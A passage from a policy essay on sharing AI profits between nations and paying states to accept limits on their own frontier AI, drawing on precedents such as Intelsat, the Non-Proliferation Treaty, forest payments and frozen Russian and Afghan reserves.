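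Iran paid much larger sums relative to incomes. In December 2010 the government raised fuel and energy prices sharply and began giving almost every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) found no sign that people worked less overall. But the government left the payment unchanged for years while prices multiplied, which erased most of what people had gained. An international scheme could avoid this by fixing payments in dollars or linking them to local prices.

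Governments can cut even popular dividends. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help close a budget deficit. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature and governor decide the amount each year. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. Unlike Alaskans, people in Malawi could not vote against the foreign politicians who cut their AI dividend.

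### Independent trusts and shared control

A trust can keep money away from both a recipient's rulers and a donor's next government. Kazakhstan's BOTA Foundation shows that a government may accept one. Swiss authorities had frozen about $84 million that American prosecutors linked to bribes for senior Kazakh officials. In 2007 Kazakhstan, Switzerland and the United States agreed to spend the money on poor young people through a foundation that the Kazakh government would not control. The World Bank supervised the foundation, and international charities helped to run it. Before closing in 2014, it provided cash payments, scholarships and social services to more than 200,000 people. Kazakhstan had an unusual reason to agree, though, since it might otherwise have received none of the money.

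A trust can also protect money without benefiting anyone. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves into a foundation in Switzerland, to keep it from the Taliban and preserve it for the Afghan people. By mid-2025 the reserves had grown to about $4 billion, and the foundation had paid out nothing for Afghans' benefit. Independence does not prevent theft either. In 2022 some of GiveDirectly's staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo stole about $900,000 intended for poor families.

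Chad tried keeping its oil revenue in the national budget under outside supervision. To get World Bank support for a pipeline, it passed a law in 1999 that reserved most of its royalties for priorities such as health and education and saved a tenth for future generations. The money went through an account in London, and a committee that included civil society representatives had to approve the spending. A few years after the oil began to flow, Chad abolished the savings fund and added security to the list of priorities. The Bank suspended its loans, then compromised, and ended its involvement in 2008. Chad could defy the Bank because it owned the oil. An AI fund would have more leverage because it could withhold the next payment, but doing so would also hurt the citizens it was trying to help.

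Togo offers a more promising model. In 2020 its government created Novissi, which sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones during the pandemic. GiveDirectly then paid to extend it to more than 100,000 people in poor rural areas, and researchers helped to choose them using satellite images and phone records. The government kept control of the programme, and the money did not have to pass through other ministries to reach people. The method missed some poor people who had no phone, which would be a serious problem in countries where many adults don't own one.

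An AI fund could let each government choose between such arrangements. A government that published its accounts and passed an outside audit, including checks that the clinics and schools existed, could take the money into its budget. Others could approve a public register of citizens and let the fund pay those citizens directly. If a government refused both, a trust could hold its citizens' share and would have to start spending it by a fixed date. Governments could still tax direct payments. That would respect their authority over public spending, but they would have to justify the tax to their citizens, which they would not have to do if the money came to them straight from abroad.

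## Using payouts to win states' consent to limits on their own AI

Some proposals would give a state a lasting share of what the leading AI developers earn, but only if it agreed either not to build its own frontier AI or to let outsiders inspect its work. Dennis and colleagues explain that a government might agree because a guaranteed share would give it less to fear from losing a race, and it may do better by cutting its own AI spending than by competing when it will probably lose. The payout a state would want depends on what it thinks it is giving up, which is very different for Malawi, South Korea and China.

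### When a state should accept

A government has good reason to accept such a deal if

expected payments + security guarantees ≥ outside option,

where each term stands for its value today. The first term allows for the chance that payments will stop. Security guarantees protect the state from powerful AI in other hands. They might include a defence pact, a promise not to use AI against the state, or a share in controlling the systems. The outside option is the likely gain from the state's own AI programme, minus the programme's cost and any penalty for refusing.

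A safer world gives a state a reason to accept limits only if its refusal would make the world less safe. If Malawi refused, the other members would probably keep to their limits and Malawians would be just as well protected, whereas China's refusal might cause the whole agreement to collapse.

#### A small state with no AI programme

Malawi would give up almost nothing by accepting limits on its own AI. Its economy produces about $13 billion a year, and Anthropic alone now spends roughly three times that on computing and infrastructure. Under MacAskill's payout formula, Malawi would get about $400 million a year if an international AI project distributed $1 trillion. With a 4% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance that payments stop, that promise is worth $2.9 billion today. Even a hundredth of that would exceed what Malawi gives up, because it will never have a frontier programme. Foreign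 inspectors would find little to inspect there, though the government might still object to them.

For the same reason, the payer gets little restraint for its money. The one important exception is that a company could escape the limits by building its data centre in a country with no AI industry, much as shipowners register their vessels in Panama. Malawi generates too little electricity to attract such a data centre, but a small state with a large dam or gas field might. If a company offered that state $500 million a year for permission to train there, a payout of $400 million would not be enough.

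#### A middle power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say over how others use their models. Such a country could plausibly try to build frontier AI, so paying it to hold back costs more.

Suppose a middle power has 50 million people and an economy of $2 trillion. Its own AI programme would cost $150 billion in today's money and have a 10% chance of success. Success would permanently raise national income by 4%, which is worth $2 trillion today at a 4% discount rate. The programme's expected gain is therefore $200 billion, or $50 billion after costs. MacAskill's formula would pay this country about $575 million a year. If the payments had a 10% chance of stopping each year, they would be worth only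 $4 billion today.

The scheme would have to pay the country $7 billion a year to close the gap with money alone, or $3 billion if the yearly risk of stopping were only 2%. The government might instead accept guaranteed access to the best models, a vote on how the project uses them, or protection by a stronger ally.

The $50 billion estimate depends heavily on the programme's assumed chance of success. If that chance were 7%, the programme would lose $10 billion on average, and the government should take almost any payment to drop it. At 12%, it would be worth $90 billion. Outsiders cannot check which figure the country's ministers believe, and the ministers have a reason to claim the higher one. If the scheme paid more to countries with promising programmes, some governments might start programmes to be paid to stop them. A formula based on population would remove that incentive, but it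 would pay some countries far more than they need to agree to the limits and others too little.

How long the limits last also affects how large the payouts need to be. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on other policies. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. A right to withdraw makes it easier for states to sign, but it also makes their consent worth less to whoever funds the payouts.

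#### A rival great power

China's payment under MacAskill's formula would be about $9 billion a year, worth $64 billion today on the same assumptions. Suppose its leaders think that stopping work on frontier AI would raise the chance of permanent American domination by 20 percentage points, and that under domination China would lose half of what it would otherwise produce. For an economy of $20 trillion a year, the expected loss is worth $50 trillion today. Compensating China for that loss would take $2 trillion a year if the payments were certain to continue. With a 10% risk each year that they stop, it would take $7 trillion a year, seven times the total profit the project distributes.

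These inputs are invented, and less worried leaders would accept much less. If they thought the chance would rise by only one percentage point, $350 billion a year would be enough. But even a much larger payment would depend on the United States keeping its word, so security guarantees matter more than money here. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several, including technology useful mainly for defence, such as better protection against missiles or biological weapons, and verifiable commitments not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities.

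Another approach is to give the rival joint control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, and each could check independently that the other was complying. China would give up its most advanced AI work because the United States was doing the same.

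*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two rival powers would each choose such a pause out of self-interest. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If AI escapes human control, both sides get −C. Racing carries a 15% risk of this, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

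A simplified version shows why W matters. Suppose the two powers are equally capable and a racer always beats a rival that pauses. If both pause, each eventually has an even chance of a safe win. When its rival pauses, a state can expect 1 − W/2 from pausing too and 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, so pausing is better if C is at least W/0.3 − 1. This means the harm from losing control must be at least 2.3 times the benefit of winning when the winner takes everything (W = 1), but only 1.3 times when W is 0.7.

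Sharing the gains with the loser lowers W, so even a payment that couldn't buy China's restraint on its own might make a mutual pause easier to agree on. The effect is limited because W also depends on how hostile the two powers are and how quickly the winner could turn its AI into military strength. Each side must also believe the other is really pausing.

Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing AI technology with a lagging state could bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Paying a rival in medicines or cash would therefore be safer than paying it in chips.

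### What Intelsat's members agreed to

Governments have made one large bargain of roughly this kind, Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization), which built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built and run it alone. It had the technology and the only rockets in the West that could launch the satellites, and COMSAT, the company Congress created for the purpose, had easily raised $200 million from investors. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose partners because President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing an American system on other countries would have been poor propaganda. Other countries also had to allow ground stations on their territory.

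The first agreements, in 1964, tied both investment and votes to use. A country that expected to carry 2% of the traffic put in about 2% of the capital and got about 2% of the votes. Members paid for the service, earned a return on their investment, and got free access to the inventions and technical data. The negotiators estimated use from long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. This helped the United States, because calls to places like Hawaii and Guam counted, and it started with 60.1% of the votes.

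New members reduced the existing members' shares, but together they could hold no more than 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

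European governments accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They got a promise to renegotiate, however, since both sides expected Europe to be stronger later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Under these agreements, COMSAT also began to hand over management, and members had a procedure for setting up regional satellite systems.

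Europe's alternatives to Intelsat soon improved further, partly because of American pressure. The United States had agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. This condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Regional networks such as Eutelsat and Arabsat competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after rich countries had lost interest in supporting it.

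This history fits the consent condition well. Small countries joined because they could not have launched satellites themselves. Middle powers accepted poor terms while they were weak and demanded better ones as they caught up. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, which remained small.

However, Intelsat was a fairly easy test of paying for restraint. Armies kept separate satellite systems, so members did not have to trust Intelsat with their defence. Forethought notes that the satellite communications market is worth about $23 billion a year even now, and nobody thought that whoever controlled it might dominate the world. Members also bought their shares, so Intelsat offers little evidence about payments to countries that contribute nothing.

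### MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill adapted this model for an international project to build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The research group Forethought published the plan in January 2026. It is tentative, and MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the details.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

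| Who holds the shares | Portion |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Other governments, companies and individuals, who buy shares in stages | 23% |
| All countries in good standing, which pay nothing | 10% |

To be in good standing, a country must not try to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs) without the project's permission. It must also refrain from cyberattacks and "other aggressive action" against members. In return it gets a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a written security guarantee that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that aren't in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

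The training limit would leave most countries free to do nearly everything they do now with AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed other proposals with thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, up to a million times lower than this limit. But the project could change its limit after a country had agreed to it. It might have good reason to lower it, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. A cautious government would want to know how far the limit could fall before the project had to pay it more.

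Several features would protect the smaller founders from the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. Countries that hold only reserved shares would have none of these powers.

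#### What the plan leaves open

It isn't clear whether the reserved shares carry votes. MacAskill ties votes to shares and gives the United States 52% of both. But he denies votes to companies, which could buy much of the 23% on sale. If non-voting shares aren't counted, the United States would hold more than 52% of the votes.

| Who buys the 23% on sale | Reserved shares vote | Reserved shares don't vote |
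|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 52% | 58% |
| Companies buy all of it | 68% | 78% |

This matters because major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all the shares on sale, the United States would reach two-thirds without any other country. The main text of the plan would restrain it by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out that requirement. Whether a country is in good standing is itself a major decision, so under the draft treaty the United States might be able to disqualify any country it chose.

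The reserved shares would give countries little influence even if they came with voting rights. India would hold about 0.9% of the total, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes another option, based on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Every country would start with the same number of votes and get more in proportion to its contribution. The effect depends on what share of the votes is divided equally. If it were 10%, each of 190 countries would start with about 0.05% of all votes.

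The plan is also vague about when payments would start. Countries would accept the training limit immediately, but the project might spend years building ever-larger data centres before it made a profit. If Malawi had to wait an extra ten years for its first payment, with the same 10% yearly risk of collapse in the meantime, the promise would be worth about $700 million today instead of $2.9 billion. Malawi might still agree, but the middle power in the earlier example would have even less reason to.

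China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Even with that concession, a minority stake without a shutdown switch would hardly give a rival great power the security guarantee it would need. The plan still offers China more than a purely American project would. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that rivals would worry about the American government misusing such a project to undermine their security or overthrow their rulers, and that the start of a large training run would be harder to hide in a joint project.

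### What happened when states were paid to hold back

#### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon rainforest. He asked other countries for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn by drilling. The United Nations Development Programme managed the money, and large contributors were to receive certificates entitling them to repayment if Ecuador extracted the oil.

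By August 2013, donors had promised about $116 million but paid only about $13 million, less than 0.5% of the request. Correa then abandoned the plan, and drilling began in 2016. Ecuador had offered to bear half of the loss, so its price was not the obstacle. Every country would benefit from lower carbon emissions whether it paid or not, so each had a reason to let others pay. Germany's development minister also refused to pay a country for not doing something, fearing that others would make similar demands. An AI scheme that relied on voluntary contributions could fail in the same way, because every country benefits when a middle power drops a dangerous project.

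In a 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, although nobody was offering to pay them to stop. They evidently cared about more than the oil revenue.

#### Norway's forest payments

Norway has had more success by paying countries after they protect their forests.

| Country | Norway's offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Up to $1 billion by 2015 | Paid, with about $1.2 billion in total by 2019 |
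| Guyana | Up to $250 million for 2010–2015 | Paid most of it |
| Indonesia | Up to $1 billion, from 2010 | First payment for results, $56 million, in 2022 |

The best evidence comes from Guyana, which Norway paid to limit forest loss. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) used a weighted mix of similar countries to estimate how much forest Guyana would have lost without the agreement. They found that tree cover loss was 35% lower than this estimate while the payments lasted, but rose again after they ended.

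The effect of the payments in Brazil is harder to judge, because much of the fall in deforestation came before they began and owed a lot to better policing. Norway stopped paying in 2019, after President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and resumed in 2023 under his successor. Indonesia cancelled its agreement with Norway in 2021, complaining that it had not been paid for emissions cuts it had already made, and the two governments signed a new one the next year.

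The forest payments to Guyana were possible because anyone can check forest cover by satellite. An AI training run is harder to see, and its operators can disguise it as ordinary computing. If payments stop, a country can start cutting down its forest the next day, but it can't quickly make up lost years of AI development. A payer could therefore stop paying for AI limits and still keep most of their effect, so a recipient should ask for stronger guarantees than Guyana had.

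#### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for a worldwide limit on a powerful technology. Most of its members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations and cancer treatment, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertook to negotiate disarmament. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban likewise supports peaceful chemistry to attract members.

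The treaty set no sum for this help. The International Atomic Energy Agency's main fund for it has recently sought about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions and usually received most of that. Split evenly among the roughly 150 countries and territories the agency assists, €90 million is about €600,000 each. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) writes that many people in the global South think the rich countries broke their side of the bargain. He concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early" if states are to accept limits in exchange.

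Yet nearly every country has joined the nuclear treaty, so €600,000 a year can't be the main reason they joined. Many had no prospect of building a bomb and gained from their neighbours' promises not to build one. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built one, but the United States had promised to defend them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

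Security therefore seems to have mattered much more than payments to the states that could have built nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war also led governments to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have seen as an affront to their sovereignty. Finke expects that governments will likewise give up more sovereignty the more they fear AI. If so, a frightening accident might make states more willing to join an AI agreement than doubling the payout would.

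### Building AI together instead

Middle powers could turn down the payments and pool their resources to build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that without such a project they must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the suppliers can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they hold back to avoid this, they fall behind economically and militarily. Accepting payments in return for restraint would leave them dependent, and perhaps weaker as well.

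The economic case rests on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of training a model, and each can then run it as much as it needs on its own computers. The article cites small steps in this direction, such as work by France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol on training a shared model without moving sensitive data across borders.

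Whether middle powers could reach the frontier is much less certain. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for California years ago and might not want to return. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with more than a million in the United States. The European Union plans to have five large centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but most of those chips would be American, so the US government could block their sale.

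The budget is also likely to be too small. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in European Union commitments and project that a leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028. Anthropic spent almost half that much on computing and infrastructure in three months of 2026, though much of that went to serving customers. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier for less money, and that a public project could concentrate on reliable AI for governments and hospitals instead of matching the largest companies at everything.

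*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* also describes an argument by another writer, Leicht, that pursuing sovereignty is a badly judged reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". A country that spends on a second-rate national model may indeed have less influence than one that makes itself essential to the leading developers, as the Netherlands has done with chip-making machines.

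Countries could gain bargaining power from a joint AI programme even without building it. In the earlier example, a middle power's own programme was worth $50 billion to it. If ten such countries split the $150 billion cost and still had only a 10% chance of success, the joint programme would be worth $185 billion to each, assuming that each gained as much from a shared system as from its own. Each could then demand nearly four times as much for giving it up. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, and includes an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats they could make.

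The threat is risky because middle powers might have to carry it out. Another frontier developer would increase competition, and Dennis and colleagues report researchers' concern that developers in a crowded market will skimp on safety tests. Middle powers could limit that danger by promising to follow the same training limits and inspections that they want the United States and China to accept.

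### Whether good standing is coercion

The strongest objection to MacAskill's plan is that the penalty for refusing, a trade ban, could coerce states into consenting. A state that turns down a payment is no worse off than before, but a trade ban takes away something it already had. Suppose that buying and selling AI products is worth $60 billion today to the middle power in the example. If that trade continues whatever the country decides, it doesn't affect the decision. If refusing means losing the trade, the country loses $60 billion to protect a programme worth $50 billion. It would then accept the limits even without a payout, so the $4 billion would only make its submission look voluntary.

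Dennis and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which host states restrict technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for concessions. They also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose unequal rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states have caused growing resentment.

One reply is that a state may refuse to trade with a country that puts it in danger. If an uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, nobody has a right to build one, and stopping a state from trying takes away nothing it was entitled to. Stauffacher makes the related point that avoiding outcomes that would endanger every country's development hardly restricts any one country's. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent. It bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund has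 paid developing countries billions of dollars to stop using the chemicals. Few people call it coercive, and every country has joined.

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to give up the same chemicals as poor ones, and to do so first. Under MacAskill's plan, by contrast, the project would train models far above the limit while forbidding outsiders to do so without its permission. The danger of advanced AI would be a more convincing reason for the limit if the limit applied to everyone. Stauffacher proposes this kind of equal treatment, with the same safety rules for any system with the same capabilities, whoever built it. A defender of MacAskill's plan could argue that one closely supervised project is safer than several competing ones. That may be true, but the countries that have to stop are entitled to ask why nearly all the supervisors should be rich allies of the United States.

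There is also a practical case for penalties. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties tend to work better when they deal with trade or finance and include a way to enforce them. They also describe a proposal for certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Without a penalty, a state could take the payments while it was weak and start building its own AI once it was strong. Losing the payments might not deter it, since by then its AI programme could be worth far more.

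The penalty could be narrower, though. MacAskill's plan would cut off a hospital's diagnostic software as well as the chips for a training run. A ban on selling large quantities of advanced chips to countries that break the limit would make a frontier programme much harder without cutting off AI services to their hospitals and schools. In the example, if such a ban cost the middle power $10 billion in lost trade and halved its programme's chance of success, the programme would no longer be worth pursuing, because its expected gain of $100 billion would be less than its cost.

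An independent panel could also decide who has broken the rules, so that members who profit from a country's exclusion don't judge the case. The panel would need a narrower test than "other aggressive action", which could cover anything from a naval blockade to a tariff. A government that signed for the money should be able to leave by giving up the money, without losing trade it had before the project existed.

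## Making the promise to pay hold when power shifts

A state that accepts limits on its own AI gives something up at once, while most of the payments it receives arrive years later. By then the host state may be much stronger and no longer need the recipient's cooperation. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides could gain from the deal, but one will later have a reason to break it, and the other can see that in advance.

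Ukraine accepted such a deal in 1994. It agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia also agreed to send fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations while the warheads were leaving. Russia delivered the fuel while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold. But the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold after the last warhead left in 1996, and Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022.

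Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to promises to pay. In a "power shift", AI makes a state far richer and stronger, so penalties that look severe today may become trivial to it. In a "type shift", new leaders take over or the old ones change their minds, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what the government will want later.

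### Paying early, in stages or into escrow

The simplest remedy is to pay before the recipient gives anything up. In the earlier example, a middle power that saw a 10% chance each year of the payments stopping would give up an AI programme worth $50 billion in return for $7 billion a year. If the payments never stopped, they would cost the payer $175 billion in present value. A single payment of $50 billion would be worth as much to the recipient at less than a third of the cost. However, the recipient can restart its programme once it has the money, so the payer has to trust it not to.

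Paying in stages limits what either side can lose. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt some of its frontier work without dismantling its programme, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. Iran kept a similar option under the 2015 nuclear deal by storing thousands of uranium-enriching centrifuges instead of destroying them. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to a higher level than before the deal.

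A paused AI programme would lose value faster than a stored centrifuge. If the cost of training frontier models keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a state that pauses for three years will have to pay 43 times as much to train one when it restarts. Stages therefore work best when the leader has also paused. If the leader keeps going, the recipient's threat to restart will quickly lose credibility, and later instalments will need some other protection.

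In an escrow arrangement, the payer hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks the deal. A payer that owes $10 billion a year forever could save $250 billion in today's money by stopping, so the deposit would have to be at least that large to deter it on financial grounds alone. But an endowment of that size would produce the $10 billion a year, so a payer that can afford full escrow might as well give the recipients the money outright. A smaller deposit is enough only if the payer has other reasons to keep its word.

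Patell and Guest point out that a payer could also break the promise as soon as it got its deposit back, or use its new power to take the assets by force. They suggest AI chips as a deposit that the payer would never need back. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and go on using them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. At $50,000 each, a million chips would make a deposit of $50 billion. If the chips last five years, the deposit loses about $10 billion in value each year unless the payer sends new ones. If the payer stopped sending them, recipients would at least have some warning.

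Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its central bank held about €260 billion, roughly a sixth of Russia's annual economic output, in countries that then froze the money. These reserves were something like a deposit, but the risk of losing them didn't prevent the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the next month that nobody had predicted the freeze. If so, an agreement should state the penalty in advance. But even a penalty of that size may not deter a government that wants something badly enough, since Russia has kept fighting for nearly five years without the money.

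### What governments can do to assets in their jurisdiction

A benefit-sharing fund has to keep its assets somewhere, and the government there could freeze them. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), about €210 billion of Russia's frozen reserves are in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Until late 2025, all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so Hungary or Slovakia alone could have ended it. In December 2025, the other members removed that veto by using an emergency article of the EU treaty, which requires only a qualified majority, to freeze the assets with no fixed end date (Kreilinger, *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025). Under the new rules, the assets can be released only if Russia ends the war, pays reparations, and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economies. The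 legal analysis *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) calls the freeze effectively permanent and argues that the EU exceeded its powers.

The EU has used the income from the assets but has not confiscated the assets themselves. Мамаев (2026), in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*, reports that Euroclear earned €3.6 billion in interest on them in the first nine months of 2026, and that the European Commission has received about €8 billion since 2024. Euroclear's head warned in November that moving the assets to another body could bankrupt the company, according to Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026).

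Russia has meanwhile retaliated through its courts. Kommersant's *Суд в Москве отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear in May to pay the Russian central bank €200 billion, and that Euroclear lost its appeal in October. In July the EU changed its rules so that European courts can stop claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. The central bank has gone to court in Brussels to seize Euroclear's records of its contacts with EU institutions that summer, according to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026).

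Recipients of AI money should therefore worry more about a freeze than about confiscation. A government can impose a freeze quickly and call it temporary, and a family waiting for its payment gains nothing from still owning the capital on paper. If a fund that pays $10 billion a year were frozen for the next ten years, its recipients would lose about $81 billion of the $250 billion its payments are worth today.

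Afghanistan lost access to its reserves because its government fell. When the Taliban took power in 2021, the country's central bank held about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Havlish v. Taliban*, and the US government blocked access to the money. Relatives of people killed in the attacks of September 11, 2001 then tried to use it to collect on their court judgments against the Taliban. Those judgments total several times the bank's American assets, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan's Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban*.

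A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the assets were immune from such claims. In March 2026, a divided court refused to reconsider, as Setty (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Bars Terror Victims' Access To Afghan Bank Funds*. Immunity protected $3.5 billion from private creditors, but it didn't oblige the US government to release the money. Washington moved the other half to a Swiss foundation, but that money hadn't reached Afghans by mid-2025 either.

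These are extreme cases, and few recipients of AI money will invade a neighbour. A coup is more likely, so an agreement should settle in advance who receives a country's payments if its government falls.

Keeping a fund in a neutral country only partly protects it. Switzerland had frozen $10.2 billion of Russian assets by late 2026, according to RBC's *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии российских активов превысил $10 млрд* (2026). A fund could divide its assets among custodians in Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, so that no single government could freeze more than a quarter of them. But shares in an American company depend on American law wherever the fund keeps them.

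### A host state's reach over its own companies

A host state can change what a company does with its money without seizing the company. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Later that month the chipmaker Intel gave the government nearly 10% of its shares in exchange for about $8.9 billion in grants that the previous administration had already awarded. Congress didn't vote on either deal. If an AI company had promised part of its revenue to an international fund, a government with this much leverage could make it choose between the fund and its licences.

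The US government's dispute with Anthropic was more hostile. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic then sought assurances that the government wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

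The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

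Anthropic kept its property after the designation, so this was not expropriation, and investors still bought its shares when it listed in November. But the majority's reasoning could endanger some forms of benefit-sharing. If a company's own influence over its models can count as a security risk, the government could more easily object to a contract that gave foreign states unmonitored copies of those models or keys to shut them down. The government would find it harder to object on security grounds to sending cash to clinics.

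### Treaties and data centres abroad

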